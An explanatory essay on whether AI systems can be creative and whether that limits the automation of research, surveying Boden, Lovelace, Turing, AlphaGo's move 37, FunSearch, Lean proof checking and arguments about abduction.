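# Can AI be creative, and does creativity limit the automation of research?

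## What does it mean to call a machine creative, and what would follow for research?

Creativity is, roughly, the ability to come up with things that are new and valuable. People have long asked whether a machine can have that ability. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) treats her remark as the classic statement of doubt. The founders of AI were more hopeful. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Margaret Boden, 2009) notes that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, often remembered as the birth of the field, named creativity, invention and discovery among its aims.

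Scientists and mathematicians try to find out what nobody yet knows. If that takes creativity, and machines have none, then machines may help with research but cannot take it over. Testing this "limit argument" requires some agreement on what "creative" means, and people who disagree about whether machines are creative often have different definitions in mind.

### New, surprising and valuable

Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas or objects that are "new, surprising, and valuable", and much of the writing on computers and creativity starts from this definition. Psychologists mostly require originality and effectiveness, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in 2012 as the "standard definition". Kim and Runco still build on those two conditions in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. Effectiveness means much the same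 as value, so the definitions differ mainly in that Boden's also requires surprise. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, list surprise among the most common additions to the standard definition.

If someone multiplies two fifty-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before, the answer is new, correct and perhaps useful, but it surprises no one. It therefore fails the three-part definition of creativity, though it seems to meet the two-part definition unless "original" already excludes routine work. Boden does not always require surprise (the definition in the 2009 article includes only novelty and value), so it would be a mistake to rely on it too heavily. But surprise seems worth keeping as a requirement in mathematics, where a computer can produce new and correct statements endlessly. A creative product, then, is a result that is new, surprising and valuable,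 however its maker reached it.

None of these conditions is easy to apply. Value depends on what a community prizes, so Boden concludes that identifying creative ideas is not a purely scientific matter. Some philosophers would drop the value condition. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, hold that an elaborate torture device could be creative even if it didn't work. Surprise varies with the audience, since an idea that astonishes a newcomer may be routine to a specialist. Boden also thinks we should ask how creative an idea is, and in which ways, rather than whether it is creative.

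Boden calls an idea P-creative (for "psychological") if it is new to its maker, and H-creative if it is new in history, meaning that as far as anyone knows, nobody had it before. Newton and Leibniz worked out the calculus independently, so whichever came second still had an idea that was new to him. Anything new in history is also new to its maker, but the reverse is often not true.

It is hard to establish that something a language model produces is "new to its maker". Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The child deserves credit for the image, unless an adult had been steering the conversation and supplying the pieces. A language model has in effect read *Macbeth* and a large share of everything else in print, and its users may supply pieces too. Researchers speak of contamination when a model's training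 data contains a test problem, its solution or its key idea. A result that is new in history avoids the simplest form of contamination, because nobody can copy a proof that did not exist, but its key idea may still have appeared in a paper about something else.

Boden also sorts creative ideas by how they come about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity searches within a "conceptual space", an accepted style of thinking with its own rules, such as a theory in chemistry or the sonnet form. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can have thoughts the old rules excluded.

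A schoolroom problem supplies small examples of exploring and combining. Duede, in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, looks at several ways of adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss paired the first number with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on:

(1 + 100) + (2 + 99) + … + (50 + 51) = 50 × 101 = 5,050.

This is exploration, because the rules of arithmetic already allowed the regrouping and someone had to notice it. One can also draw the sum as a triangle of dots, with one dot in the top row and 100 in the bottom row. Two such triangles form a 100-by-101 rectangle, and half of its 10,100 dots is again 5,050. This connects addition to the area of a rectangle, so it can serve as an example of combination, though the labels are debatable for examples this small.

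Nikolai Lobachevsky's geometry is a standard example of transformational creativity. Euclid's fifth axiom amounts to saying that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point not on that line. Lobachevsky dropped the axiom and allowed more than one parallel. In his geometry, the angles of every triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, which is impossible in Euclid's.

Boden admits that there is no sharp line between exploring and transforming, since even a trivial change of rule permits something that was not possible before. Boden also thinks that professional scientists, including Crick and Watson, spend nearly all their time exploring. As of 2009, Boden judged combination the hardest kind of creativity for AI, because programs could easily combine ideas but lacked the general knowledge needed to tell which combinations were interesting. Developers have since trained language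 models on something close to that knowledge, so this judgement needs new evidence.

### Product, process and agent

Someone who asks "is it creative?" may be asking about a result, the process that produced it, or whoever produced it, and the answer can differ for each.

A computer can also sum the numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them one at a time. The product is the same as Gauss's, 5,050, but the process is completely different because it doesn't use any pattern in the numbers. Duede finds no consensus on what makes a process, or way of reaching a result, creative, but general agreement that guessing, pure luck, random processes, and brute force (mechanically checking every possibility) don't count.

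Real cases can mix the two. The four colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer. There are infinitely many maps, so no machine could check them all. Appel and Haken showed that every map, once redrawn in a standard form, must contain at least one arrangement from a finite list. The computer then verified that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest counterexample, meaning the smallest map that needs five colours. Hence no such map exists. Duede thinks it is misleading to call the computer's share brute force, as many people do, because the machine carried out a plan that Appel and Haken had devised, and people could in principle have done the checking by hand.

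Whether the maker is creative is a separate question. The philosopher Berys Gaut imagines a person who accidentally knocks over some paints in a studio and produces a beautiful picture. Few would call that person creative. Some philosophers conclude that a creative maker must act on conscious intentions, which would rule out present AI whatever it produced, while Pearson and colleagues want to abandon that condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore distinguishes whether a computer could behave as if it were creative from whether it could really be creative. Boden regarded the second as a philosophical question with no clear answer, and told even the youngest readers not to expect one in their lifetimes. Philosophers had not reached agreement by December 2026.

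### How the systems work

As of December 2026, the debate is mostly about language models and systems built around them. A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, developers show it text with the continuation hidden, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. A training program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the piece that came next. After training on trillions of pieces, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, including a mathematical argument. To do this well, it has to learn a good deal about what the text describes, but it is trained throughout to predict text that people have already written.

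Reinforcement learning changes the training target to high scores from a grader. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training program adjusts the weights to make whatever led to high scores more likely. In mathematics, the grader can be an automatic check of the final answer or of a formal proof. Nobody has to supply the intermediate steps, so in principle training can reward a line of reasoning that no person has written down. Researchers dispute how often this happens and how often the model only becomes more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

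AlphaGo, an older system, shows the two stages clearly. This Go program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from 28.4 million moves in 160,000 games between people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It then played some 100 million games against earlier versions of itself, and its training favoured the moves that had occurred in winning games. During a match it also looked ahead through a search tree, the branching set of possible steps towards a solution. It could not follow every branch, so it used its networks to pick out the promising ones and pruned the others, which means it dropped them without exploring them.

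Repeated attempts matter even after training. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs. If each run independently has probability *p* of solving a problem, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1% and 500 runs, that chance is more than 99%. The formula somewhat overestimates the chance of success because real runs are not fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Repeated runs are also useful only if something can recognise the correct attempt among the failures. And if *p* is zero, more runs don't help. Much of the argument over AI and creativity is about whether *p* is very small or zero for the problems people care about.

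Duede describes FunSearch, a system published by Google DeepMind in 2023 that joins a model to a checker in this way to look for large cap sets. In eight dimensions, a cap set is a collection of strings of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. A language model writes a short program that ranks candidate strings, a second program builds the set and scores it by size, and the better programs go back to the model as examples to improve on. After about a million rounds, FunSearch had found a cap set of 512 strings, up from the previous record of 496.

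The checker is simple in a case like that. For proofs in general, researchers increasingly use Lean, a formal language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person or machine writes the definitions, theorem and argument in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and from what came before. If the kernel accepts the proof, and the proof has no extra axioms or gaps, the theorem as written follows from those axioms. The kernel could contain an error, but that is a much smaller worry than an error in a long proof on paper.

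A check in Lean applies to the formal statement as written and does not show whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. In a well-known example, Lean sets 3 − 5 equal to 0 for the natural numbers, so a formula copied carelessly from a textbook may state something else, perhaps something trivially true. A theorem with contradictory assumptions also passes, because anything follows from a contradiction. Somebody therefore has to read the definitions and the statement. The check also does not show whether a result is new or interesting, or how anyone found it. In terms of Boden's definition, it establishes correctness, which is one part of value.

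### The limit argument

To reach the conclusion that AI cannot take over research, the limit argument needs four premises.

1. Some indispensable step of research needs creativity.
2. Current AI systems lack that creativity.
3. The lack will last.
4. Nothing else that AI systems do can stand in for it.

The argument that research requires creativity and current AI lacks it is valid only if "creativity" means the same thing in both claims. If it means producing creative work, the first claim is nearly true by definition, and the second has to be checked result by result. If it means being a creative agent, the second claim is easier to defend, but someone then has to explain why a proof or a discovery would need a maker with intentions. If it means a creative process, both claims leave the most to find out.

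Evidence for premise 1, that research needs creativity, has to come from examining how people reached past results, which steps delayed them, and how much of the work was routine. Studies of machines provide little evidence about this premise, except when a machine completes a supposedly creative step by plainly mechanical means.

Whether current AI lacks creativity (premise 2) depends on what particular systems, identified by date, have produced and how they produced it. Judging this requires the prompts, the number of failed attempts, the human contributions, and a search of earlier literature for the key idea, along with the finished result. Such evidence goes out of date quickly, and a failure in 2024 is weak evidence about a system released in late 2026.

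Premise 3 is a forecast, so we cannot observe directly whether it is true. People can assess it using arguments from principle, which go back to Lovelace. One example is the claim that a system trained on past work can only rearrange it. They can also look at whether AI has since done things that critics once said it could not do. Someone could accept that AI lacks creativity today without having a firm view on this premise.

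To assess premise 4, on substitutes, we need evidence on whether machines can use scale, speed and automatic checking to get results that people reach by having ideas, on what sorts of problem, and with what resources. People use creativity partly because they cannot try a million things, and a machine can. This approach is best suited to problems where success is easy to check. Duede points out that the possibilities in the cap set problem multiply too fast for brute force, which is why it looked like a problem that needed creativity.

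A solved problem can therefore bear on different premises, depending on how the AI system solved it. If the system settles an open question by a creative process, that counts against the claim that AI lacks creativity. If it uses some other process on a question people thought needed creativity, the result counts against the claim that creativity has no substitute, or suggests that the question never needed creativity. We cannot always tell which has happened. Duede grants that FunSearch's approach may well be creative in a general or engineering sense, but finds no specifically mathematical creativity in it.

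## Does creativity require a mind?

If creativity requires a mind, a machine could produce new, surprising and valuable results without being creative. Many philosophers think creativity does require a mind, but they disagree about which part of a mind is essential. The answer matters for research because only some of the proposed parts would affect a machine's results.

### Lovelace's objection

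Lovelace published her remark in the notes to her translation of an article about the Analytical Engine. She wrote that the Engine could not originate anything but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The argument can be spelled out as follows.

1. A computer does only what people have ordered it to do.
2. Something that only carries out orders originates nothing.
3. So whatever is new in a computer's output comes from the people who gave the orders.

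Alan Turing replied to Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that proposed judging a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a person's. Turing said that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought that people who deny that machines can surprise us assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. A programmer can know every rule in a program without knowing where the rules lead, just as a mathematician can know Euclid's axioms without knowing every theorem that follows from them. If nothing that follows from given rules can be original, then proving a new theorem in geometry is not original either.

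On the second premise, Turing asked how anyone could be certain that his own original work had not simply grown from what his teachers taught him. He expected critics to answer that any surprise from a machine came from a creative act in the observer, so the machine deserved no credit. He thought this answer changed the subject to consciousness. That seems right, because the critic is no longer talking about what machines can produce.

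The first premise fits some early programs better than current ones. Harold Cohen began work on his computer painter, AARON, in the 1970s, and the Tate has exhibited its pictures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on creativity. Cohen wrote AARON's drawing rules himself, so the style was arguably his. The developers of a language model write its training procedure, but they do not write the rule that leads to a particular sentence, and they usually cannot find that rule. Turing expected something similar, writing that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what went on inside it.

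### The Lovelace test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, tried to turn the objection into a test. They thought Turing's test encouraged trickery, since a program may fool people only because its makers are cunning. Roughly, a system passes their Lovelace test if its human designer cannot account for how it produced its output. According to Vice, the output must also not be a hardware fluke, and the system must be able to repeat the process that led to it.

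A designer's inability to explain a network's output is a fact about the designer, so it is a poor test of the network's creativity. If researchers developed a method for tracing every output back through the network's weights, a network that had passed the test would then fail it, though neither the network nor its output had changed. By the same standard, a composer would stop being creative once neuroscientists could explain how she composes.

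It is also unclear how much the designer has to explain. Hardly any system passes if "we trained it on these games and it searched for strong moves" is enough. But if the designer must explain why each weight has its value, nearly every large network passes, perhaps including one that reliably mislabels pictures of dogs. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), an article on Bringsjord's views, points out that surprise alone cannot settle the matter either.

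Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, also found the original test too hard to measure. R&D World describes his replacement, the Lovelace 2.0 test, in which a person asks the system for a type of work, such as a story, and sets conditions it must meet. A referee checks that the request is possible. The work doesn't have to be beautiful. This test is much easier to apply because it depends only on the output. But it measures how well a system handles unusual requests, and a system could do that well without having an idea that is new to anyone.

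### Intention and responsibility

Gaut's example of the person who knocks over some paints suggests that a creative maker has to intend something. Other examples point the same way. A snowboarder's tracks may form a lovely pattern that only someone high above can see, and we would not call the snowboarder creative for it. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, argue that creativity always requires the right kind of process. They also think it would be nonsense to call a sunset creative, since no agent made it. (They also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on creativity.) In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency* they apply the point to AI art. Their reasoning, with that of others who agree, comes to this:

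1. To call a maker creative is to praise it.
2. Praise is due only to those who are responsible for what they do.
3. Makers are responsible only for what they do, in some sense, intentionally.
4. AI systems have no intentions.
5. So AI systems are not creative.

The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan rejects the first premise. In his view, "creative" came to sound like praise because we tend to praise artists and not flukes, but the word need not express praise. Pearson and colleagues, who discuss his view, think it dismisses the link between creativity and praise too quickly. They suggest that calling something creative expresses approval, which becomes praise when the maker is a person. We can approve of a machine's ability to produce good work without thinking that the machine deserves anything, so on this view the second premise no longer matters.

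The intention condition in the third premise is harder for people to meet than it looks. Gaut himself, along with the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, holds that creativity needs some spontaneity, because someone who knew from the start exactly what the result would be and how to get there would have no creative work left to do. A mathematician who has struggled with a problem for weeks may get the key idea on a walk. She intended to solve the problem, but she could not have intended to have that idea. One possible explanation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that earlier effort keeps strengthening connections in the brain after attention has moved elsewhere. If so, the last step is not something the person does. People therefore meet the condition only in a general form, by having a goal and working towards it.

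Whether AI systems can meet even that form (premise 4) depends on whether a goal has to be conscious. Daniel Dennett argued that we can ascribe beliefs and desires to anything if doing so predicts its behaviour well, and we treat people this way without inspecting their mental states. Someone who insists on conscious goals will reject this. Tom McClelland, whom Pearson and colleagues quote, calls the result a stalemate, since a defender of machine creativity can say that agency does not need consciousness without giving anything up.

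The intentions behind an AI system's work might instead belong to the people who programmed it, chose its training data or wrote the prompt. Pearson and colleagues answer that none of these people can foresee what the system will produce. But human makers don't fully foresee their work either, so this answer is not enough by itself. Supervision may be a more helpful comparison. A professor who sets a student a problem intends the student to solve it, but doesn't get credit for the student's idea unless the professor also suggested the key lemma. Similarly, how much of an AI result belongs to its users depends on what they supplied.

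The spilled paint example shows that accidents aren't creative, but not that creativity requires intention. Langland-Hassan compares a trained network to a guitar tuned to an open chord. When someone strums it, the notes harmonise because of the tuning, not by accident, though the guitar intends nothing. Pearson and colleagues add that one good result could still be a fluke, and that an instrument that always plays the same chord isn't creative. They define creativity as an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly, neither at random nor by mechanical repetition. A stated intention is good evidence of this ability, but so are repeated success and a capacity to adapt when something goes wrong. The definition also covers people who succeed only once, such as Emily Brontë, who published one novel, because writing it took many smaller creative steps.

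This account seems the most useful for research, where a track record is usually available, but part of the case for it is weaker. Pearson and colleagues found that the phrase "creative AI" had become much more common in books since about 2017. They take this as suggestive evidence that writers are increasingly comfortable describing AI as creative, which they think counts against the intuition that creativity requires conscious intention. They admit that some of those writers may be denying that AI is creative. "Creative AI" can also be just the name of a product category, and common usage can be mistaken.

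### Understanding, judgement and experience

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics who think a machine can behave cleverly without having a mind usually say that it lacks consciousness, does not understand the symbols it handles, or does not care about what it is doing.

John Searle gave the best-known argument about understanding in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, the man looks up which symbols to send back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. One common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the room as a whole might understand. Whoever is right, the understanding Searle had in mind makes no difference to the answers, because he built the example so that they are perfect without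 it.

"Understanding" also has an everyday meaning that we can test. Someone who understands a method can usually explain it, notice when it will fail and adapt it to a new case. People do not always manage this in their best work. Kant thought that artistic genius was mysterious even to the person who had it, and *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) quotes a 1969 observation that people play Go without knowing how they play so well. AI systems can partly meet the everyday standard, to a degree that varies between systems and tasks.

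Another common requirement for creativity is the ability to judge one's own ideas. The chemist Linus Pauling said that to have good ideas you must have many, and learn which ones to throw away. As some evidence for this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who found that eminent creators tended to do their best work in the years when they produced the most. People often misjudge their own ideas and can still be creative, so creativity cannot require perfect judgement. Machines can already do some of this filtering, for example by discarding proofs that fail a check in Lean.

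In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Lindsay Brainard grants that current AI may produce new and valuable things, but argues that creativity requires curiosity, a motivation to pursue knowledge and similar goods, and that AI systems lack it. Human motives are more mixed than this suggests. Watson wrote that he and Crick set out to beat Pauling at his own game, and Paul MacCready said that he took up human-powered flight because he needed prize money to pay his debts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gaut uses both cases to argue that outside rewards can drive creative work. Experiments on the effect of rewards conflict. In one, children who expected a prize made less creative drawings, while in another, students who expected payment came up with more creative titles for stories. Watson may have been curious as well as competitive, but if a little curiosity among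 other motives is enough, the condition becomes hard to apply to people, let alone to machines.

Conscious experience is the condition that people most clearly meet, at least while awake, though many of their ideas form unconsciously. Nobody knows whether an AI system could be conscious, and as of December 2026 there was no agreed test for machine consciousness.

### Value, luck and brute force

Philosophers also disagree about whether creativity requires producing something valuable. Dustin Stokes argues that value does not belong in the definition, because learning that something is valuable doesn't explain what it is or how it works. Defenders of the requirement reply that "creative" is like "progress", a word we use only for changes we think are good.

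Creative crimes look like a counterexample, since a new way of cheating investors may be ingenious but only cause harm. Paisley Livingston answers that a creative product need only be effective for its purpose. Gaut says it need only be good of its kind, so an evil device can be creative if it works well as an evil device. Hills and Bird's failed torture device is a problem for both answers, because it kills its victims before they suffer much and so is ineffective even as a torture device. Duede cites Hills and Bird and the philosopher Julia Langkau on whether an approach can be creative regardless of how its result turns out.

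Mathematics has gentler examples. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it in 1890. Kempe's method of swapping colours along connected chains of regions was still a real idea, and Appel and Haken used it in their 1976 proof. It seems odd to say that Kempe became less creative when Heawood found the mistake. One could reply that the idea was valuable even though the proof was wrong, in which case the value condition still holds. Either way, the dispute matters little for automation, because a system that produced only ingenious failures would not replace researchers.

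Nearly everyone agrees that luck and brute force are not creativity. A lucky result does not show that its maker could do it again, and a machine that tries every possibility will succeed again, but without using anything it has learned about the problem. Both luck and brute force come in degrees. Alexander Fleming did not plan for mould to land on his bacteria in 1928, but he noticed that the bacteria near it had died and followed this up. A process can therefore involve a good deal of randomness and still count as creative, if something in it can tell a promising accident from a useless one.

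### Move 37

AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, is a good test of these conditions. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players had long used the third line to secure territory and the fourth to gain influence, and some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. DeepMind later said the program had estimated the chance of a human making that move at about one in ten thousand.

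AlphaGo chose its moves by simulating continuations of the game. Its policy network, which had learned from human games, gave each possible move a starting probability *P*. At each step of a simulation, the program followed the move with the highest value of *Q* + *u*. Here *Q* is the average result of the simulations that had already tried the move, and *u* is a bonus for exploring, roughly proportional to

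*P* / (1 + *N*),

where *N* is the number of times the program had tried the move. At first the bonus favoured moves that looked natural. As *N* grew the bonus shrank, and the results counted for more. To score a new position, AlphaGo combined the estimate of a second network, the value network, with the outcome of a quick simulated game played to the end. When the simulations were over, it played the move it had tried most often. A move that people would almost never make started with a small bonus, but it could still win out if the simulations that tried it went well.

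AlphaGo beat Lee in four games out of five and introduced other unfamiliar ways of playing, so this was not luck. It was not brute force either, because no machine could check every legal Go position. Halina puts the number of positions at about 10^170, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the known universe.

Halina compares AlphaGo with animals that appear to solve problems by insight. In one experiment, researchers hung food from a perch on a long string. On their first attempt, some ravens pulled up a length of string, held it under one foot and repeated this until they reached the food. Psychologists who study animals look for two abilities behind this kind of success: trying out actions mentally before performing them, and applying general knowledge of how things work to an unfamiliar problem. Halina argues that AlphaGo had the first ability, because it tested moves in simulated games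 before choosing one, but lacked the second. It could play only the standard 19-by-19 game and could not have adapted to even a small rule change, such as the extra points that Tibetan Go gives for holding all four corners.

That narrowness limited AlphaGo, but language models in December 2026 can attempt problems in almost any field that people write about. How well they apply a method from one field to another remains to be tested.

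Halina also credits AlphaGo with transformational creativity, because it overturned ways of thinking that Go players had shared for generations. Lee said AlphaGo had shown that moves people thought were creative were conventional. Whether Halina is right depends on how we define the conceptual space. AlphaGo changed the space if it consists of the players' proverbs and standard sequences, but only explored it if it consists of the rules of Go, since the program never considered a move that the rules forbade. The program seems to have explored the space of legal moves, and in doing so to have transformed how the players thought.

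Nobody disputes that AlphaGo's move 37 was strong, but whether it was creative depends on which conditions for creativity one accepts. Few people would say that AlphaGo was conscious, curious or responsible for the move, but it did evaluate its options and pursue a goal in Dennett's sense.

### Duede's disciplinary creativity

Duede defines disciplinary creativity as the creative use of a discipline's specific expertise to solve a problem that its experts value. His clearest example is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which used specialised tools that connect two apparently distant parts of number theory. By contrast, he imagines physicists who design a working vaccine using only statistical mechanics. They may be very creative, but they do not show creativity in immunology. Duede places FunSearch's cap set result in the same category, because only the system's scoring program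 contained anything specific to the problem. That judgement may not apply to a model that has learned from the mathematical literature and uses the field's own methods.

An answer may reveal little about whether the process that produced it was creative. Gauss's pairs, the triangle of dots and the computer's step-by-step addition all give 5,050 as the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100, but Duede calls only the computer's method uncreative. A full proof reveals more, because a reader can see whether it uses some structure in the problem or works through a long list of cases. It still doesn't show how many failed attempts came before it, or whether anyone enjoyed finding it.

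Duede expects AI to greatly increase the number of problems we can solve, and worries that scientific work may lose some of its value if expertise is no longer central to it. This is a serious worry about what research is for, but it is not a reason to think that the problems will go unsolved. The patients in his example would still accept the physicists' vaccine.

### What follows for automation

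Each condition matters for automation only if a system that failed it would do worse research. In a simple case, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, and researchers suspected a flash of insight. Halina explains that biologists later found wild crows of Betty's species making hooked tools as part of their natural behaviour. This made it more doubtful that Betty had an insight, but she got the food whether or not she had one.

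If two systems produce the same proof, mathematicians can use either one, even if only one of the systems is conscious or morally responsible in the sense used in the arguments above. A philosopher can therefore deny that any AI system is creative and still expect AI to take over research. To argue that creativity limits automation, the philosopher would have to show that some step of research fails when the system doing it has no conscious experience or bears no responsibility.

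These conditions may still determine who deserves a prize or whose name goes on a paper. *Nature*, for example, has refused since 2023 to accept a language model as an author because it requires authors to be accountable for their work. Rules like this can keep people involved in research, but institutions could change them.

Lacking one of the other conditions would show in a system's work. A system that judged its ideas badly would pursue too many poor ones, and one with shallow understanding would fail when a problem changed slightly. Someone who agrees with Brainard could argue that an incurious system would choose dull questions or give up too early. Someone else might say that good judgement depends on experience. Either claim could be right, and each predicts a weakness that people can look for by comparing which questions machines and mathematicians choose and how far they get with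 them.

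## Can a system trained on past work go beyond it?

Many people who expect AI to remain uncreative base their argument on how language models learn. They think these models are limited to "recombination", which means making things by combining pieces of what they have already learned.

1. A language model can only recombine pieces of past work.
2. Some research results are not recombinations of past work.
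3. So a language model cannot produce those results.

If this argument is right, larger models trained in the same way will not help. But it depends on what counts as a piece. If the pieces are letters, it is true that the system only rearranges pieces of past work, but false that rearranging them cannot produce anything new, because every published theorem rearranges familiar symbols. If the pieces are whole ideas, it is more plausible that rearranging them cannot produce anything new. But the claim that the system can only rearrange them needs evidence, since a system that can put letters in any order may not be limited to ideas it has seen before.

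*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) distinguishes four ways in which mathematicians create concepts, and suggests that current models mostly recombine and search over building blocks they have learned. If so, they could not invent a new basic concept, however long they ran. Gangloff admits that this premise may be wrong. It is inferred from a pattern in what AI has produced so far, and nobody has proved it.

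### Changing the rules as a kind of search

In 2006 the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins put Boden's account of creativity into formal terms. His framework has four main parts:

- a universe *U* of all possible concepts of some type, including those nobody has thought of
- rules *R* that mark out which members of *U* people accept as belonging to a style or theory (Boden's conceptual space)
- a search method *T* that starts from the concepts found so far and generates more
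- an evaluation *E* that scores how valuable each concept is.

In geometry, *U* could be every statement about points and lines, and *R* could pick out those that follow from Euclid's axioms. *T* is how a geometer looks for theorems, and *E* is the geometer's judgement of which theorems are worth having. Exploratory creativity means using *T* to find concepts that satisfy *R* and score well on *E*.

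Keeping *R* and *T* separate is useful. A geometer may never find a theorem that follows from the axioms, because her way of searching doesn't lead to it. A search can also go outside the accepted concepts, and if it finds something valuable there, that is a reason to change the rules.

Wiggins pointed out that the rules are written in some language. All the sets of rules that can be written in that language form another universe, *U*′, which can have its own rules, search method and evaluation. Changing the rules of a field is then a search through *U*′, so on this account transformational creativity is exploratory creativity applied to sets of rules.

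Lobachevsky's geometry shows how little searching this can take. A program that replaced Euclid's five axioms with their denials, one at a time, would reach Lobachevsky's starting point in at most five steps. People found it much harder to see that the result was worth having. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri assumed that the fifth axiom was false, hoping to derive a contradiction, and proved a good deal of what we now call non-Euclidean geometry. He found the results so repugnant that he took them as proof that Euclid was right.

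A program can search through sets of rules as well as within them, so the fact that transformation changes the rules does not show that machines can't do it. Transformation may still be much harder than exploration, because *U*′ is often far larger than *U* and judging a set of rules may require exploring much of the space it defines.

A critic could object that the program's method for changing rules is fixed. A programmer could add another level that changes that method, but the levels have to stop somewhere. The same seems true of people, who don't choose how their brains learn. The objection therefore gives no reason to treat machines differently, unless people can change their methods without following another method.

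### New definitions from old ones

The second premise, that some results are not recombinations, also faces the reply that mathematicians build every new definition from older ones. A group, for example, is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the set. The operation must be associative, some member must leave the others unchanged, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. Lean rejects any definition that uses an undefined term. Repeatedly replacing the terms in its mathematical library with their definitions eventually leads to a small stock of basic notions.

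This reply shows that recombination is not by itself a limit, since mathematicians do it too. But it doesn't show that language models are good at it. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about 10^129 ways to write thirty words in a row, and nearly all of them are nonsense. Someone has to find the few combinations that are worth defining. (The mathematician Timothy Gowers has a similar interest in how people prune the search for a proof so drastically.)

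### Zahavy's missing jump

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, locates the limit in abduction, using a distinction from the philosopher Charles Peirce. Peirce divided inference into deduction, induction and abduction, and illustrated them with a bag of beans. If all the beans in the bag are white and these beans came from it, we can deduce that these beans are white. If we keep drawing white beans from the bag, we can infer by induction that all its beans are white. If we find white beans on the table and guess that they came from the bag, because that would explain them, we are using abduction. Abduction can also propose a new rule to explain something puzzling.

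Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for the abductive "jump" to new premises. His main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity.

The first argument is that induction could not have produced general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. Experiments had shown that an object's inertial mass (how hard it is to accelerate) and its gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls it) agreed to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce, so training would not have pushed it to replace Newton's theory.

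Nor could deduction have produced it, because Einstein needed new premises, and deduction only works out what follows from premises one already has.

Zahavy concludes that Einstein arrived at the equivalence principle by imagining physical experience. The principle says that the local effects of gravity and of uniform acceleration are the same. Einstein pictured someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space, who would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. Zahavy thinks a system that only reads text cannot reason this way, and suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act.

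Zahavy concedes that a language model that started with Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. It might even catch the mistake that led Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to abandon nearly correct equations in 1913, which delayed Einstein by two years. Zahavy also says that ARC puzzles, where the solver works out a hidden rule from two to five examples, already require an abductive leap. A model that solves them can therefore do some abduction. This leaves the narrower claim that models cannot find new premises through imagined physical experience.

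This narrower claim also has problems. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that a body may be enough for abduction but doesn't seem necessary in every case, and gives Max Planck as an example. In 1900 Planck explained the radiation from hot objects by assuming that they exchange energy in fixed amounts, and it is hard to see what bodily experience could have suggested this. The paper also considers a proposal that Einstein's insight was to recognise two separately developed ideas as the same thing. The agreement between inertial and gravitational mass was already in print, so a system trained on the physics literature would have had this fact, though it would still have had to notice that the fact needed explaining.

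Another critic cited there points out that Einstein's route was not the only possible one. Physicists including Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations by treating gravity as a field somewhat like electromagnetism, without starting from the falling observer. But they already knew the equations, so this doesn't show that anyone would have first discovered them that way.

*LLMs can't jump* is a position paper and reports no experiments, but some tests of abduction exist. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) gave models incomplete descriptions of small invented worlds and asked for hypotheses to explain some observations. The models were accurate when the world was simple and one hypothesis was enough. In harder cases, they often gave hypotheses that explained every observation but were more complicated than needed. The models seem capable of abduction but weak at it.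 However, none of the tasks required anything like a new theory of gravity.

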